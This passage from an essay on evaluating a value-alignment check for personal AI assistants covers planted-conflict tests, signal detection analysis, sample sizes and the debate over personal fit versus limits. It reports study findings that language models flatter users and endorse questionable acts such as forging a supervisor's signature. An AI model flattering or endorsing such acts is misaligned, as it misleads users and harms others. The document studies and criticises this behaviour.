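A third group could see a sham check based on a stranger's profile. If trust rises as much in this group as in the group that sees the real check, the increase has little to do with the information in the real check. Researchers could also give some users an assistant with 5 conflicts per 100 outputs and others one with 40. A useful check should widen the gap in trust between these assistants, while a check that only reassures users would raise trust in both.

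The proportion of conflicts affects how carefully people read. Half of the answers in Palod and colleagues' study were wrong, but users who find a conflict in every second email will probably become suspicious. A rate of 20% is a compromise between realism and having enough conflicts to analyse. Palod and colleagues also paid participants for each correct judgement. That suits problems with right answers, but here it might encourage people to recall their earlier decisions rather than judge the outputs.

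None of the planted emails should reach a real student. The researchers should tell users afterwards which emails they planted, because a supervisor might otherwise think worse of the assistant for mistakes it did not make.

### Who decides what counts as a conflict

In a test of personal fit, the user should judge whether an output matches her values, because a researcher could misread her questionnaire. If the same labelling model supplies both the check's warnings and the answers counted as correct, the check will look perfect even when it is wrong.

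The test collects the supervisor's decisions about what counts as a conflict before she reads the assistant's reasons for refusing. If she read those reasons first, she might adopt them, and the conflict would not be recorded. In the *Science* experiments, reading one chatbot's responses or talking to it changed people's minds about whether they had behaved well.

A later change of mind may be justified, since the check may remind her of something she had overlooked. A delayed, blinded judgement can help to tell whether it was. A few weeks after the test, she would see the disputed requests again, each with two possible replies, without learning which one the assistant wrote or the check's result for either. If she still prefers the refusal, she has probably reconsidered. If she returns to her original decision, the assistant or the check probably swayed her.

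Some of her answers will change for no clear reason. If she reverses herself on 15 of 100 requests without having seen any assistant or check, we can't expect even a perfect check to match her every time. The researchers could count only the requests she answered consistently and report the rest separately. That would make the main result more reliable, but the test would be easier than real life, where she may most need help with the cases she is unsure about.

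### A check that raises acceptance and catches less

In this invented example, users judge 100 outputs, of which 20 conflict with their values.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts rejected, out of 20 | 8 (40%) | 6 (30%) |
| Good outputs rejected, out of 80 | 8 (10%) | 2 (2.5%) |
| Outputs accepted | 84 | 92 |
| Conflicts accepted | 12 | 14 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 20 | 16 |

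Acceptance rose from 84 to 92, but users caught a smaller share of the conflicts, 30% instead of 40%. A company that looked only at acceptance would call this result a success. If users' trust also rose, part of that increase would be undeserved.

With the check, users wrongly rejected six fewer good outputs but missed two more conflicts. This trade is worthwhile only if a missed conflict does less than three times as much harm as a wrong rejection. That may well be true for film recommendations. For the supervisor, rejecting a good draft takes a few minutes of rewriting, while missing a bad one could make a student lose the degree.

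The figures also reveal what went wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell two kinds of thing apart, separates the ability to distinguish them from the readiness to say yes. The usual measure of ability is

d′ = z(share of conflicts rejected) − z(share of good outputs rejected)

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Without the check, d′ is −0.25 − (−1.28), or 1.03. With it, d′ is −0.52 − (−1.96), or 1.44. So users became better at telling conflicts from good outputs, but they also became much more willing to accept everything. If they had remained willing to reject 10% of good outputs, the same ability would have let them catch about 56% of the conflicts. The designer should therefore keep the information in the check and remove whatever makes it so reassuring, such as a green tick on every draft it doesn't flag.

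One user's results could not support this conclusion, because the difference between 8 and 6 could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30%, researchers would need about 360 judgements of conflicting outputs in each group. If every judgement were independent, 18 people per group could provide these by judging 20 conflicting outputs each. But some people are more careful than others, so one person's judgements tend to be correlated. Even a correlation of 0.1 would raise the number to about 52 people per group.

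### Whether a system should match each user's values

The test treats the user's own decisions as correct. Some people would reject this because a user's values can be harmful or mistaken, or can conflict with those of the people her assistant deals with.

One argument for fitting an assistant to its user's values is that it will otherwise follow someone else's, usually its developer's, and those are not neutral. Yun and colleagues cite a survey by Jakesch and others in which people who build AI emphasized fairness more than the general public did, while the public prioritized safety, privacy and performance. The supervisor also signs her emails and has to answer for them. An assistant that overrides its user for her own good can also be oppressive, like the medical robot in Hegemann and colleagues' scenarios.

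The case for limits is strongest when someone wants help to do harm. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* also tested 11 language models on 6,560 statements about questionable actions, including one from a person who was considering copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work in order to submit it. Most replies took no clear position, but of those that did, an average of 47% endorsed the action described. An assistant that forged a signature because its user cared about success and not honesty would fit her values very well, but nobody should count that as a good result.

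But the two sides disagree less about mistakes than they seem to. A user may value friendship highly and still tell a chatbot that she was right to exclude a friend from a party. If the chatbot agrees, it matches her opinion but may work against her values. Someone who favours personal fit can therefore object to flattery too, as long as fit means serving what the user cares about rather than repeating what she just said. However, an assistant could justify almost any interference by claiming to know what she really values, so it should tell her why it disagrees and leave the decision to her.

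Conflicts between a user's values and other people's interests are the hardest to settle. A supervisor might believe, after careful thought, that no emergency justifies an extension. An assistant that refuses every student would fit his values, but the students bear the consequences and had no say in choosing the assistant. Yun and colleagues quote the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who says the task is to find "fair principles for alignment" that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. One such principle for a university might be that a person must read every request that mentions illness or bereavement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly propose aligning a system with the standards of its social role.

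However, developers or employers who write these limits could use them to impose their own preferences. A rule that emails must sound positive about the university mainly serves the university, so it is harder to defend than a rule against forging signatures. I think personal fit should be the default, with narrow limits for serious harm and for decisions that other people have a right to influence. Users should be able to read the limits and challenge them.

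A value check can respect both aims by reporting on each separately. The strict supervisor might see that a refusal fits his values but breaks the department's rule on bereavement. The planted-conflict test would then need a second set of correct answers, which the department and its students could agree on without seeing the supervisor's. A single combined score would hide cases where the assistant serves its user well but harms someone else.
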